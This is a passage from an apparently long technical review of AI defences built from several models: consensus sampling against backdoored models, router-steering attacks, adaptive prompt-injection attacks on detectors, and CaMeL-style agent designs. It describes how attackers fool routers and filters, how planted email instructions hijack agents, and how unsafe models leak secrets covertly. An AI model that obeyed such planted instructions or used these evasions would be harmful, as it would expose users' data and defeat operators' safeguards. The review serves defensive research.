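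The theorem holds for every set U, so nobody has to define or recognise unsafe answers. The other k − s models can behave in any way. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the trade-off is the best possible: any other method has a higher worst-case ratio of its own risk to the safe models' risk, unless it more often returns no answer.

### A worked example

Take three models, of which at least two are safe, and let the system try five times. There are only three possible answers, A, B and the unsafe answer U:

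| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Average of all three, f | 40% | 29.9% | 30.1% |
| Average of the two lowest, g | 30% | 19.95% | 0.1% |
| Chance of acceptance, g/f | 75% | 67% | 0.3% |

A plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its answer, is unsafe 30.1% of the time. Consensus sampling draws the unsafe answer, U, just as often but accepts it only about once in 300 draws.

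Z is 30% + 19.95% + 0.1% = 50.05%. The system returns nothing with probability 0.4995⁵, or 3.1%. It returns U with probability 0.969 × 0.1/50.05, or 0.19%, which is within the theorem's limit of 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%. It would return nothing about half the time with one round, and about once in a thousand requests with ten. Ten rounds would raise the limit to 1%, but the probability of returning U would still be only 0.2%.

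The guarantee holds only if the reported probabilities are true. Suppose model 3 runs on someone else's server and still answers U 90% of the time, but reports a probability of zero for it. The lowest two reported probabilities then average 0.05% and all three average 0.067%, so the system accepts U 75% of the times it is drawn. Overall, the system would return U about 31% of the time, slightly more often than the plain mixture. The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities itself or trust whoever does, which would make it difficult to combine rival companies' models.

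### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Suppose a jailbreak raises the probability of U to 80% in models 1 and 2. The limit becomes 5 × 80% = 400%, which is too high to rule anything out. If those models split the remaining 20% between A and B in the same proportions as before, consensus sampling returns U 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the plain mixture.

Even if the jailbreak works only on model 1, two of the three models are unsafe, but s = 2 allows for only one. The system then returns U 71% of the time. Setting s to 1 would allow for two unsafe models, but then a single hostile model could make the system return nothing every time by giving zero probability to every sensible answer.

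Kalai and colleagues think consensus sampling is better suited to defending against backdoors than jailbreaks. An attacker plants a backdoor in a model during training so that the model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. To defeat consensus sampling, the attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s models. If separate companies trained the models, the attacker would have to compromise several of those companies.

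A jailbreak requires no such access, and one prompt often works on many language models, much as attacks transfer between image classifiers. Consensus sampling protects a system from a minority of unsafe models, but a shared jailbreak can make every model unsafe at once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the method would help against jailbreaks only if better safety training first made the individual models more resistant.

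The method also limits how much secret information an unsafe model can pass on in an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models' effect on the output is equivalent to taking R candidate answers written by the safe models alone and either choosing one or returning nothing. A choice among these R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2.6 bits per answer when R = 5. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so an unsafe model could still leak it over a long series of requests, but would need at least 26 answers.

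One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third was a version of it that hid a card number in every picture. A plain mixture of the three would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did in 30 trials. It returned no picture 37% of the time with one round, but always returned one with four rounds.

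This was an easy case because the two safe sources had identical probabilities. The formula predicts Z = 50% here, so the system should return nothing 50% of the time with one round and 6% with four. The results fit these predictions within their wide margins of error. Models from different developers would agree much less.

### When honest models rarely agree

Consensus sampling returns an answer only if the safe models both give it a reasonable probability. To measure their overlap, take the lower of their two probabilities for each possible answer and add these up. In the worked example, the overlap of models 1 and 2 is 50% + 39.9% + 0.1% = 90%. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with two safe models out of three, the chance of returning nothing is at most

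(1 − overlap/2)^R

whatever the third model does. Here that is 0.55⁵, or 5%.

Real answers are much longer, and small differences between models add up. Suppose two safe models differ only in style. At certain points in an answer, they choose between two equally good wordings. One model picks the first wording 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. With one such choice, the overlap is 80%. With 100 independent choices it is about 4%, and with 500 it is less than 0.001%.

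At an overlap of 4%, a hostile third model could make the system return no answer about 90% of the time with five rounds. Getting this below 5% would take about 135 rounds, and the limit on risk would then be 135 times the risk of the safe models. If the safe models' risk is 0.1%, the limit is 13.5%. The system would also have to write up to 135 complete answers and compute every model's probability for each one.

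The choices may not be fully independent, since a model tends to keep using the style of punctuation it started with. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found very little overlap even between models trained by the same method. They call this a crucial limitation. The designer also faces a tradeoff, because models with different training are less likely to share a flaw but also less likely to give the same answer similar probabilities.

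Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. The simplest is to use the method where there are few possible answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Another is to have a small, trusted model write the final answer, while the large models only supply short hints or check the result. They leave these two mostly to future work. A third is to multiply the acceptance probability by a fixed factor, capped at 100%. This greatly reduces how often the system returns nothing, but multiplies the limit on risk by the same factor.

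### Reliable consensus sampling

A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025), removes the option of returning nothing. Its method, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps a record of the rejected answers. If every round fails, it selects the s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these answers, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the answer with the largest total.

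The system now always answers, but its limit on risk has a second term:

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe answer, and nothing in the theorem keeps it low.

In the worked example, the fallback runs 3.1% of the time. By then the system has rejected five answers, most of them probably U. If U is one of the two selected answers, the system outputs it, because model 3 gives U 90% and no model gives A or B more than 60%. This happens in about a third of fallback runs. The overall risk rises from 0.19% to about 1.2%, more than twice the original method's limit of 0.5%.

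The paper argues that (1 − Z)^R becomes negligible as R grows. This is true if R is much larger than 1/Z, but with long answers Z can be so small that no practical number of rounds is enough. The fallback would then decide almost every answer, and the guarantee would be of little use.

The experiments appear to favour the new method strongly. Its average "safe rate" was 77%, compared with 13% for ordinary consensus sampling. But this rate is the share of all requests for which a safe model wrote the returned answer, so it counts returning nothing as a failure. Separating the outcomes gives a different picture:

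| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Fewer than half | Reliable version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 16% | 12% | 73% |
| Half | Reliable version | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Working together | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Working together | Reliable version | 68% | 32% | 0% |

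The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models, but it also returned between 1.6 and 2.2 times as many answers from unsafe ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a bad answer does more harm than no answer. With the hidden flaws that Kalai and colleagues had in mind, a bad answer would usually do more harm, because the user can't tell that anything is wrong.

Even these figures are only a rough guide to risk. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is designed to accept that answer if the safe models could have written it too. The researchers also used simulated unsafe models, which they made by altering the probabilities of ordinary ones.

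The paper also proposes a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to use the fallback or return nothing. In another addition, if someone later judges an answer unsafe, the system stops using, for similar requests, the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In simulations, about 90% of the models singled out this way were unsafe. But this step works only if someone can recognise an unsafe answer, and consensus sampling was attractive mainly because it didn't require that.

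## Routers that choose which model answers

A router saves money by running only one model for each answer, whereas a blend runs them all. If a pupil asks the homework assistant to convert metres to feet, a small, cheap model is good enough, but a geometry proof may need a large, expensive one.

A typical router is a small classifier that reads the query x and gives it a score S(x) for difficulty. The system compares this score with a threshold τ:

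S(x) < τ: the cheap model answers

S(x) ≥ τ: the expensive model answers

The operator sets τ using a sample of typical queries. Setting it at the median score, for example, sends half of them to each model. The router has to cost much less to run than the expensive model, or it would use up the savings. This also limits how much the operator can spend on defending the router.

### The weakest model within reach

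Under a veto, adding a component can only reduce the number of inputs that work for the attacker. Adding a model behind a router can increase it, because each model is another possible target. The attacker's overall success rate is

Σᵢ rᵢ · aᵢ

where rᵢ is the share of the attacker's queries that go to model i, and aᵢ is the success rate against that model. Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time on model A and 60% of the time on model B. If the router splits the queries evenly, the jailbreak works 32.5% of the time. An attacker who can send every query to B succeeds 60% of the time, and the work that went into protecting A makes no difference.

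The attacker does face one extra difficulty, because the same prompt has to steer the router and get a useful answer from the model, and these requirements can conflict.

A cheaper model can be harder to attack than a more expensive one. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 open models by usefulness and by security, meaning how well they refused harmful requests and resisted malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B came ninth for usefulness but first for security, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B came fourth for usefulness and ninth for security. Their router favours models with good security when it estimates that a query is security-sensitive. This estimate adds another classifier that an attacker could fool by making a harmful query look ordinary.

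Choosing the safest model for each request may also be little safer than using one well-chosen model for everything. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested this with 44 models and 393 harmful requests, evaluating the router on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Routing reduced harmful answers by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. Almost all of this gain came from settling on a better single model, not from matching models to requests. The router did better when its training data included the same kinds of request, but attackers can try new kinds.

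### Forcing the expensive model

In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues attacked four open-source routers that choose between two models. One compares each query with past queries for which people had ranked the models' answers. Another, called matrix factorization, predicts which model will do better from learned numerical descriptions of queries and models. The third is a small language model trained as a classifier, and the fourth is a larger language model that rates each query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

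The attack puts a short piece of text in front of the query. An automated search varies this text and keeps the changes that raise the router's score. The search doesn't use the query, so an attacker can run it once and put the same text in front of any question. For the slowest router, the search took about half an hour on one GPU.

When the attacker could compute the target router's scores, the added text moved an average of 94% of the cheap model's queries to the expensive model and never moved a query the other way. When Shafran and colleagues developed the text on one router and used it on another, the average was 70%, but on a multiple-choice test the results ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers.

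The same texts also worked on commercial routers, but not equally well. On Unify, they moved 79% to 91% of the cheap model's queries to the expensive one and raised the cost of processing the test questions by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 texts moved every query to a more expensive model, which raised costs more than eightfold, and the rest had no effect.

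The added text rarely confused the model that answered. On school maths problems, where the expensive model was much better, the attack raised the share of correct answers from 44–50% to 63–67%. With GPT-4 as the expensive model, the share rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Where the two models were about equally good, scores hardly changed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that routers, unlike language models, can't cope with messy input.

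Most of the added text was gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can often detect. For one router, such a filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to also favour text about as probable as a normal query. In the example they tested, the same filter setting caught none of the new queries. The attack's average success rate fell only from 94% to 81%.

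They also considered having a language model judge or rephrase every query, but the extra model calls could cancel the savings from routing. A cheaper option is to look for users whose queries go to the expensive model unusually often. But some of those users will have hard questions, and an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

These attacks cost the operator money. A user who pays a flat price gets the expensive model every time, or an attacker runs up the operator's bill. No safeguard fails, and if the expensive model is better protected, the attack makes harmful answers less likely.

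### Reaching a less protected model

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of harm on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the expensive model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one. The average success rate they report, above 80%, fits only the attacks that force the router to choose the expensive model. To test the danger to safety, they tried to steer 50 harmful requests, each in plain form and in four jailbroken versions, to Mixtral. Across nine combinations of router and attack, they diverted between 6% and 92% of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o, averaging 33%.

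The table's columns for ordinary queries show Shafran and colleagues' results, averaged over three tests in which the attacker had full knowledge of the router. The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' most successful attack on each router.

| Router | Ordinary queries moved to the expensive model | Ordinary queries moved to the cheap model | Harmful prompts moved to the cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
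| Comparison with past queries | 96% | 27% | 45% |
| Matrix factorization | 93% | 74% | 92% |
| Small classifier | 100% | 53% | 23% |
| Difficulty rating by a larger model | 87% | 3% | 36% |

Steering a query to the cheap model is harder than steering it to the expensive one, probably because adding text tends to make a query look more complicated. Zhang and colleagues found that some texts meant to lower the router's score raised it instead.

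Their results also show how much danger a router adds before anyone attacks it. On their own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the harmful prompts and Mixtral to 76%. Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold so that half of these prompts went to each model, and the formula above then predicts a rate of 43%. The four systems actually gave harmful answers to between 40% and 45% of the prompts, roughly four times the rate for GPT-4o alone. A real operator would set the threshold on ordinary traffic, so the share of harmful prompts going to Mixtral could be higher or lower.

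Steering then raised the rate of harmful answers on all four routers. On the matrix factorization router, the best attack sent 96% of the prompts to Mixtral and raised the rate from 43% to 73%. That is almost exactly what the formula predicts, so the added text did little to weaken the jailbreaks. On the other three routers, the best attacks raised the rate to between 51% and 59%. Some jailbreaks were much harder to steer than others. On two of the routers, the attacks hardly changed which model received a jailbreak that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes.

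The evidence that attacks on routers can raise costs is strong, since two teams have shown it on four open-source routers and one of them also on three commercial ones. The evidence that such attacks can weaken safety comes from one study of one pair of older models. The study shows that the danger can be serious but depends heavily on the router and on how much worse the weaker model's protection is. Operators can reduce the danger by putting the same filters around every model, so that an attacker gains less by steering a query.

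### A detector for rerouting attacks

Combining several routers didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues had the four routers vote on where to send each query, attacks meant to send queries to the expensive model still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Text that worked against one router generally worked against the others too.

They then built a detector, also called RerouteGuard, which checks queries before they reach the router. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones, judges whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind, and takes a majority vote. They trained it on texts from three existing attacks, and it caught nearly all new texts from the same attacks. It takes 0.009 seconds per query, much less than any of the four routers. It misclassified about 4% of genuinely difficult queries, so it would wrongly block some of the questions for which users most need the expensive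 model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who knew about it. An attacker who could see the router's and the detector's scores never succeeded. One with full access to both, including their gradients, succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector.

The result of zero may overstate how well the detector works. In that attack, the search checked only whether the added text looked suspicious by itself, whereas the detector checks the whole query. A search that scored whole queries might have succeeded more often. The detector was also tested only against attempts to force the use of the expensive model, so we don't know how well it would stop someone from steering a harmful request to a weaker one.

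### Routers in deployed products

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, uses a router to choose between models. That same month, the security vendor Adversa AI claimed in *PROMISQROUTE* that adding a few words to a harmful request could make the router send it to a less secure model. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a real case, but they did not test GPT-5. Adversa AI's claim is weak evidence because the company sells AI security, but Zhang and colleagues' results on other routers make the attack plausible.

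Since then, companies have also started using routing as a safeguard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch, almost all biology queries went to Opus 5. An update in August 2026 reduced this rerouting by about 85%, but requests in areas such as virology and toxicology are still sent to Opus 5.

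This design reverses the attacker's goal. Someone who wants dangerous help has to keep the request on the stronger model, because a switch only gets them a less capable one. The classifier therefore works like a veto on Fable 5. A false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer, so Anthropic can more easily set a wide safety margin.

The system's safety depends on the fallback model. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated systems in which a second model takes over a task when the first fails to flag a malicious instruction hidden in it. The same attack on the first model's ability to notice such instructions could raise or lower the overall harm, depending on which model took over. Anthropic describes its Opus models as having "strong safeguards" of their own, which can block a request even after a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your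 conversation with Opus 5* adds that users see a notice and the name of the model that answered. This is fair to users, but it also shows an attacker that the classifier flagged the request. The staged attack on filters was so efficient because it had this kind of feedback.

OpenAI's coding tool Codex similarly sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a personal blog post. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs an additional safety check on some requests and may let the user retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips this check but still has other safeguards. Because the user can choose the model with fewer checks, the system is safe only if Luna's remaining safeguards are strong enough for what it can do.

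### Choosing a model at random

An operator could prevent steering altogether by choosing the model at random. The attacker then can't know which model will answer, and a jailbreak that works on only one of three models succeeds only a third of the time. But the attacker can send the same prompt again. If each try has a probability p of success and the system makes a new random choice every time, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

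1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Models on which the attack works | One try | Three tries | Ten tries | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 70% | 98% | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 459 |

The number of tries an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of models. Running a hundred different models would be very expensive for the operator, but an attacker can send 459 queries for very little money.

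Even for a single try, choosing a model at random isn't always an improvement. The attacker's success rate is the average over all the models, so an operator who knows which model is the most robust would do better to always use that one. Random choice helps when every model has some weakness but no single prompt works on many of them. Since jailbreaks often transfer between models, p may be much closer to 1 than to 1/3. Random choice also makes an automated search noisier, but attackers can average over repeated queries, as they did against image classifiers.

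The defence is more useful when the attacker gets only one chance. Suppose a hotel hides an instruction on its web page that works on one of the three models behind a travel assistant. A traveller who asks about the hotel once has a one-in-three chance of getting the manipulated answer, whereas they would be certain to get it if the assistant always used the vulnerable model. However, if a thousand travellers ask, about 333 will get it.

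Limiting retries can help too, but the limit has to be strict. With p at 1/3, even three tries give the attacker a 70% chance of success. The operator can also assign each account permanently to one randomly chosen model. Repeating the same prompt is then useless, and the attacker needs a new account for each new draw. But an attacker who works out which model they have can design an attack for it.

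Detection can stop an attacker before they succeed. Suppose the operator notices each failed try with probability d and closes the account the first time. The chance that the attacker succeeds before this happens is

p / (p + d·(1 − p))

With d at 50%, an attacker whose prompt works a third of the time still succeeds half the time. If the prompt works only 1% of the time, the attacker's chance of success falls to 2%. Detection therefore helps most when each try is already unlikely to work.

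Companies don't close an account after one suspicious request, because many of these requests are harmless. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may suspend access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If an operator acted only after ten failed tries, the attacker with a one-in-three chance per try would still succeed 98% of the time. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, including those its biology classifiers flag, but the cost is small for someone who needs only a few retries.

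## AI agents: adding injection detectors or separating the models' roles

Most of the attackers discussed so far have been users trying to get something out of a model. An AI agent also faces attackers whose text it reads while it works. Take an assistant that can search a user's inbox, read emails and send new ones. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One, from a stranger, contains a hidden line telling any AI assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys this prompt injection, the stranger gets the invoices and the user may never find out.

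The attacker only has to send an email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, list other things such an attacker might want the assistant to do, such as deleting an urgent message before the user sees it, or writing to a colleague in the user's name and asking them to ignore a security alert. The assistant is vulnerable because the user's request and the emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another.

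Some designers of AI agents add a model that looks for planted instructions. Others split the work between two models, so that the model reading the emails cannot take any action. Researchers often test both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. It combines these tasks with planted instructions to make 629 test cases, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

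### Adaptive attacks on detectors

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection. They had four methods and chose those that seemed most likely to work against each defence. They used gradients, which work poorly on text, against only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. In the search attack, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

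Defences without a detector did badly. Two of them use extra prompting to keep the agent on the user's task, and the search beat both more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore planted instructions. Its published attack success rate was 2%, but the search raised it to 96%.

Four of the defences were detectors. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product whose design is not public. The search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo cases and received the detector's confidence score after each try. The table shows the results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a standard planted instruction that comes with AgentDojo. The last column counts only the cases in which the search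 succeeded.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine notes.

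The results also depend on the agent's own model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and 49% with PIGuard. With Protect AI it succeeded 81% of the time, but that figure leaves out attacks that the detector made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted.

People did better than the search. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search. But the best individual who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%.

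Some of the contest's figures are hard to interpret. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard, compared with 9% without it. This is probably because the two challenges drew different people, or because some contestants kept resubmitting an attack that worked, rather than because PromptGuard helped the attackers.

### Running the model twice

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tried to detect injections without training a detector. They reasoned that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted instruction and hardly at all on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent's model a second time on the same emails or web pages, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the text. If both runs produce the same proposed action, the text probably prompted it.

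Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's emails and the agent tries to forward the invoices. If the second run tries to forward them too, MELON raises an alarm. If the user had asked the agent to forward the invoices, only the first run would try to do so.

To compare two actions, MELON turns each into a list of numbers, a and b, that represents its meaning, and computes

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

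MELON raises an alarm if the similarity between actions in the agent's two runs is above a threshold. A hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting the planted one, so MELON stores every action from the second run and compares each new action in the first run with all of them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, MELON and a defensive prompt together cut the attack success rate to 0.32%.

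The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defence. By chance, it found injections that worked only in the first run. When the search was given MELON's paper and code, it soon produced injections that stay inactive when the task is a summary, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

To defeat an ordinary ensemble, an attacker needs several models to fail on the same input. MELON, by contrast, catches an injection only if the injection works in both runs, so the attacker wants the runs to behave differently. This is easy to arrange because the runs have different instructions.

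### Stacking detectors

Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem, and say their attacks worked even against several guardrails at once. But they tested each defence separately and give no success rate for two detectors together. The closest test put a detector in front of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injections. The table compares MetaSecAlign with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B it was made from.

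| Detector | Search succeeded, Llama 3.3 | Median tries | Search succeeded, MetaSecAlign | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

Training the model noticeably lowered the attack success rate only when combined with MELON, but a successful attack typically took two to six times as many tries. This fits the view that added layers make an attack take more effort without preventing it. Even 93 tries are little work for an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the assistant. We can't tell from the test how well two detectors with different weaknesses would work together.

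Nasr and colleagues think detectors still help against unsophisticated attackers. Their results for PIGuard support this, since it stopped the fixed attack completely. Their results for PromptGuard give much weaker support, since it reduced that attack's success only from 30% to 26%.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only how often each injection works. A language model uses that feedback to rewrite the injection six times. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Giving the attacker PIGuard's scores lowered that success rate to 23%. The rewritten injections became better at getting past the detector but worse at directing the agent. The same trade-off reduced the success of staged attacks on filters.

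Vague requests made the attacks more likely to succeed. PIGuard let through 17% of attacks when the user had specified the whole task and 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, though the second figure is based on only 24 attacks. A planted instruction hardly stands out in a document that is supposed to contain instructions.

Newer models resist injections better even without a detector. The rewritten attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5. But persistent attackers still get through. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack frontier models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first attempt, but 8% to 19% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt.

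### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, such as those for sending emails or deleting files, but never sees text from outside sources. A reader processes that text but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's answers by name, without seeing what they contain.

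Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design and closed it with CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and enforces rules about where data may go. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner reads the request and a description of the available tools. Before anything opens the email, it writes a short program:

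```
message = newest_email()
address = reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line, fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because anyone could have written it.
3. The interpreter gives the reader the email and the question. The reader has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels this address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
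4. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the rule for sending emails, which might allow only recipients whom the user already trusts. If the address is on that list, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The reader may try to follow it, but it has no tool for doing so, and the program has no line that forwards the inbox. The attacker can instead try to make the reader return the attacker's address as Bob's. This would have worked in the 2023 design. If the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document, the attacker would have received it. In CaMeL, the rule in step 4 blocks the outgoing email or lets the user decide whether to send it.

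### What the design guarantees

Separating the models provides a guarantee called control flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the planner alone fixing which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Outside text can't add an action to the program, but it can still influence the values the program uses, such as an address or an amount of money, and the answer to a condition like "if the meeting is tomorrow". Only the interpreter's rules protect those values and answers.

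*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) precisely defines when an agent is secure against leaks of private data. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if everything an attacker can learn from it, they could also learn from the imaginary one. Suppose the user asks the assistant to open a link in an email if their bank balance is above €1,000. The owner of the linked page learns something about the balance from either agent, so this leak comes from the user's request rather than a prompt injection.

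These guarantees depend on several assumptions. *SoK* notes that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the rules are correct. A user who pastes in text from an attacker's website would break the first assumption. The interpreter must have no serious bugs, and the tool descriptions must be trustworthy because, as *SPA* (2026) points out, the planner reads them when it chooses what to do. Even if these assumptions hold, information can leak indirectly, for example through the time a program takes to run or through a series of steps that the rules allow individually.

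### How many tasks the agent still completes

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL. They reasoned that their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their test cases, because CaMeL's planner makes its plan without seeing the injection. They also wrote that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

Ma and colleagues did test CaMeL, using the same attacker as for the detectors, on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, chat and travel. They left out the office tasks, which include email, because their long documents often kept the agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's.

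| Agent's model | Tasks completed: no defence | PIGuard | CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: no defence | PIGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 44% | 26% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77% | 47% | 53% | 8.7% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 33% | 28% | 35% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 46% | 39% | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

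CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate on every model, but agents using it completed only 26% to 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without it. For most of the models, this drop was only a little larger than the drop with PIGuard, and GPT-5.4 mini completed more tasks with CaMeL than with PIGuard. The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were all in the travel tasks.

Other tests found a similar pattern. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. In *CapLite*'s (2026) tests on small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used more than three times as many tokens as an agent without a defence.

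Some tasks fail because CaMeL's planner doesn't know what format a tool's output will have. An ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that processes the output before it exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, got reasonable results only after adding the output formats to the tool descriptions. Someone has to do this only once for each tool, so these failures seem avoidable.

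A harder problem is that some requests can't be planned in advance. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", the planner would have to read the list first, and anyone who can write to the list could then give the planner instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect few such requests for an email assistant, but other agents may get many. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that defences sharply reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed. According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of that benchmark's tasks with any model tested. CaMeL also needs extensive rules written for each kind of software, so planning may not be the only reason it failed.

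Newer designs are less strict. SecureClaw lets the agent react to what it reads, but checks its actions separately. It completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, and few attacks succeeded. ROPE, which Ma and some of the same colleagues built, checks only that sensitive values such as a payee come from the user. On GPT-4o mini, it completed 60% of tasks and let through 4% of the rewritten attacks. In its own tests, CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost, and let through no attacks.

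### What remains exposed

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still deliver false or harmful text. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can rewrite the message. The model that reads the calendar could also hide private data in a reply using invisible characters, or include a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. Rules about who may receive the data can limit such leaks, but they don't stop an injection from making the message false.

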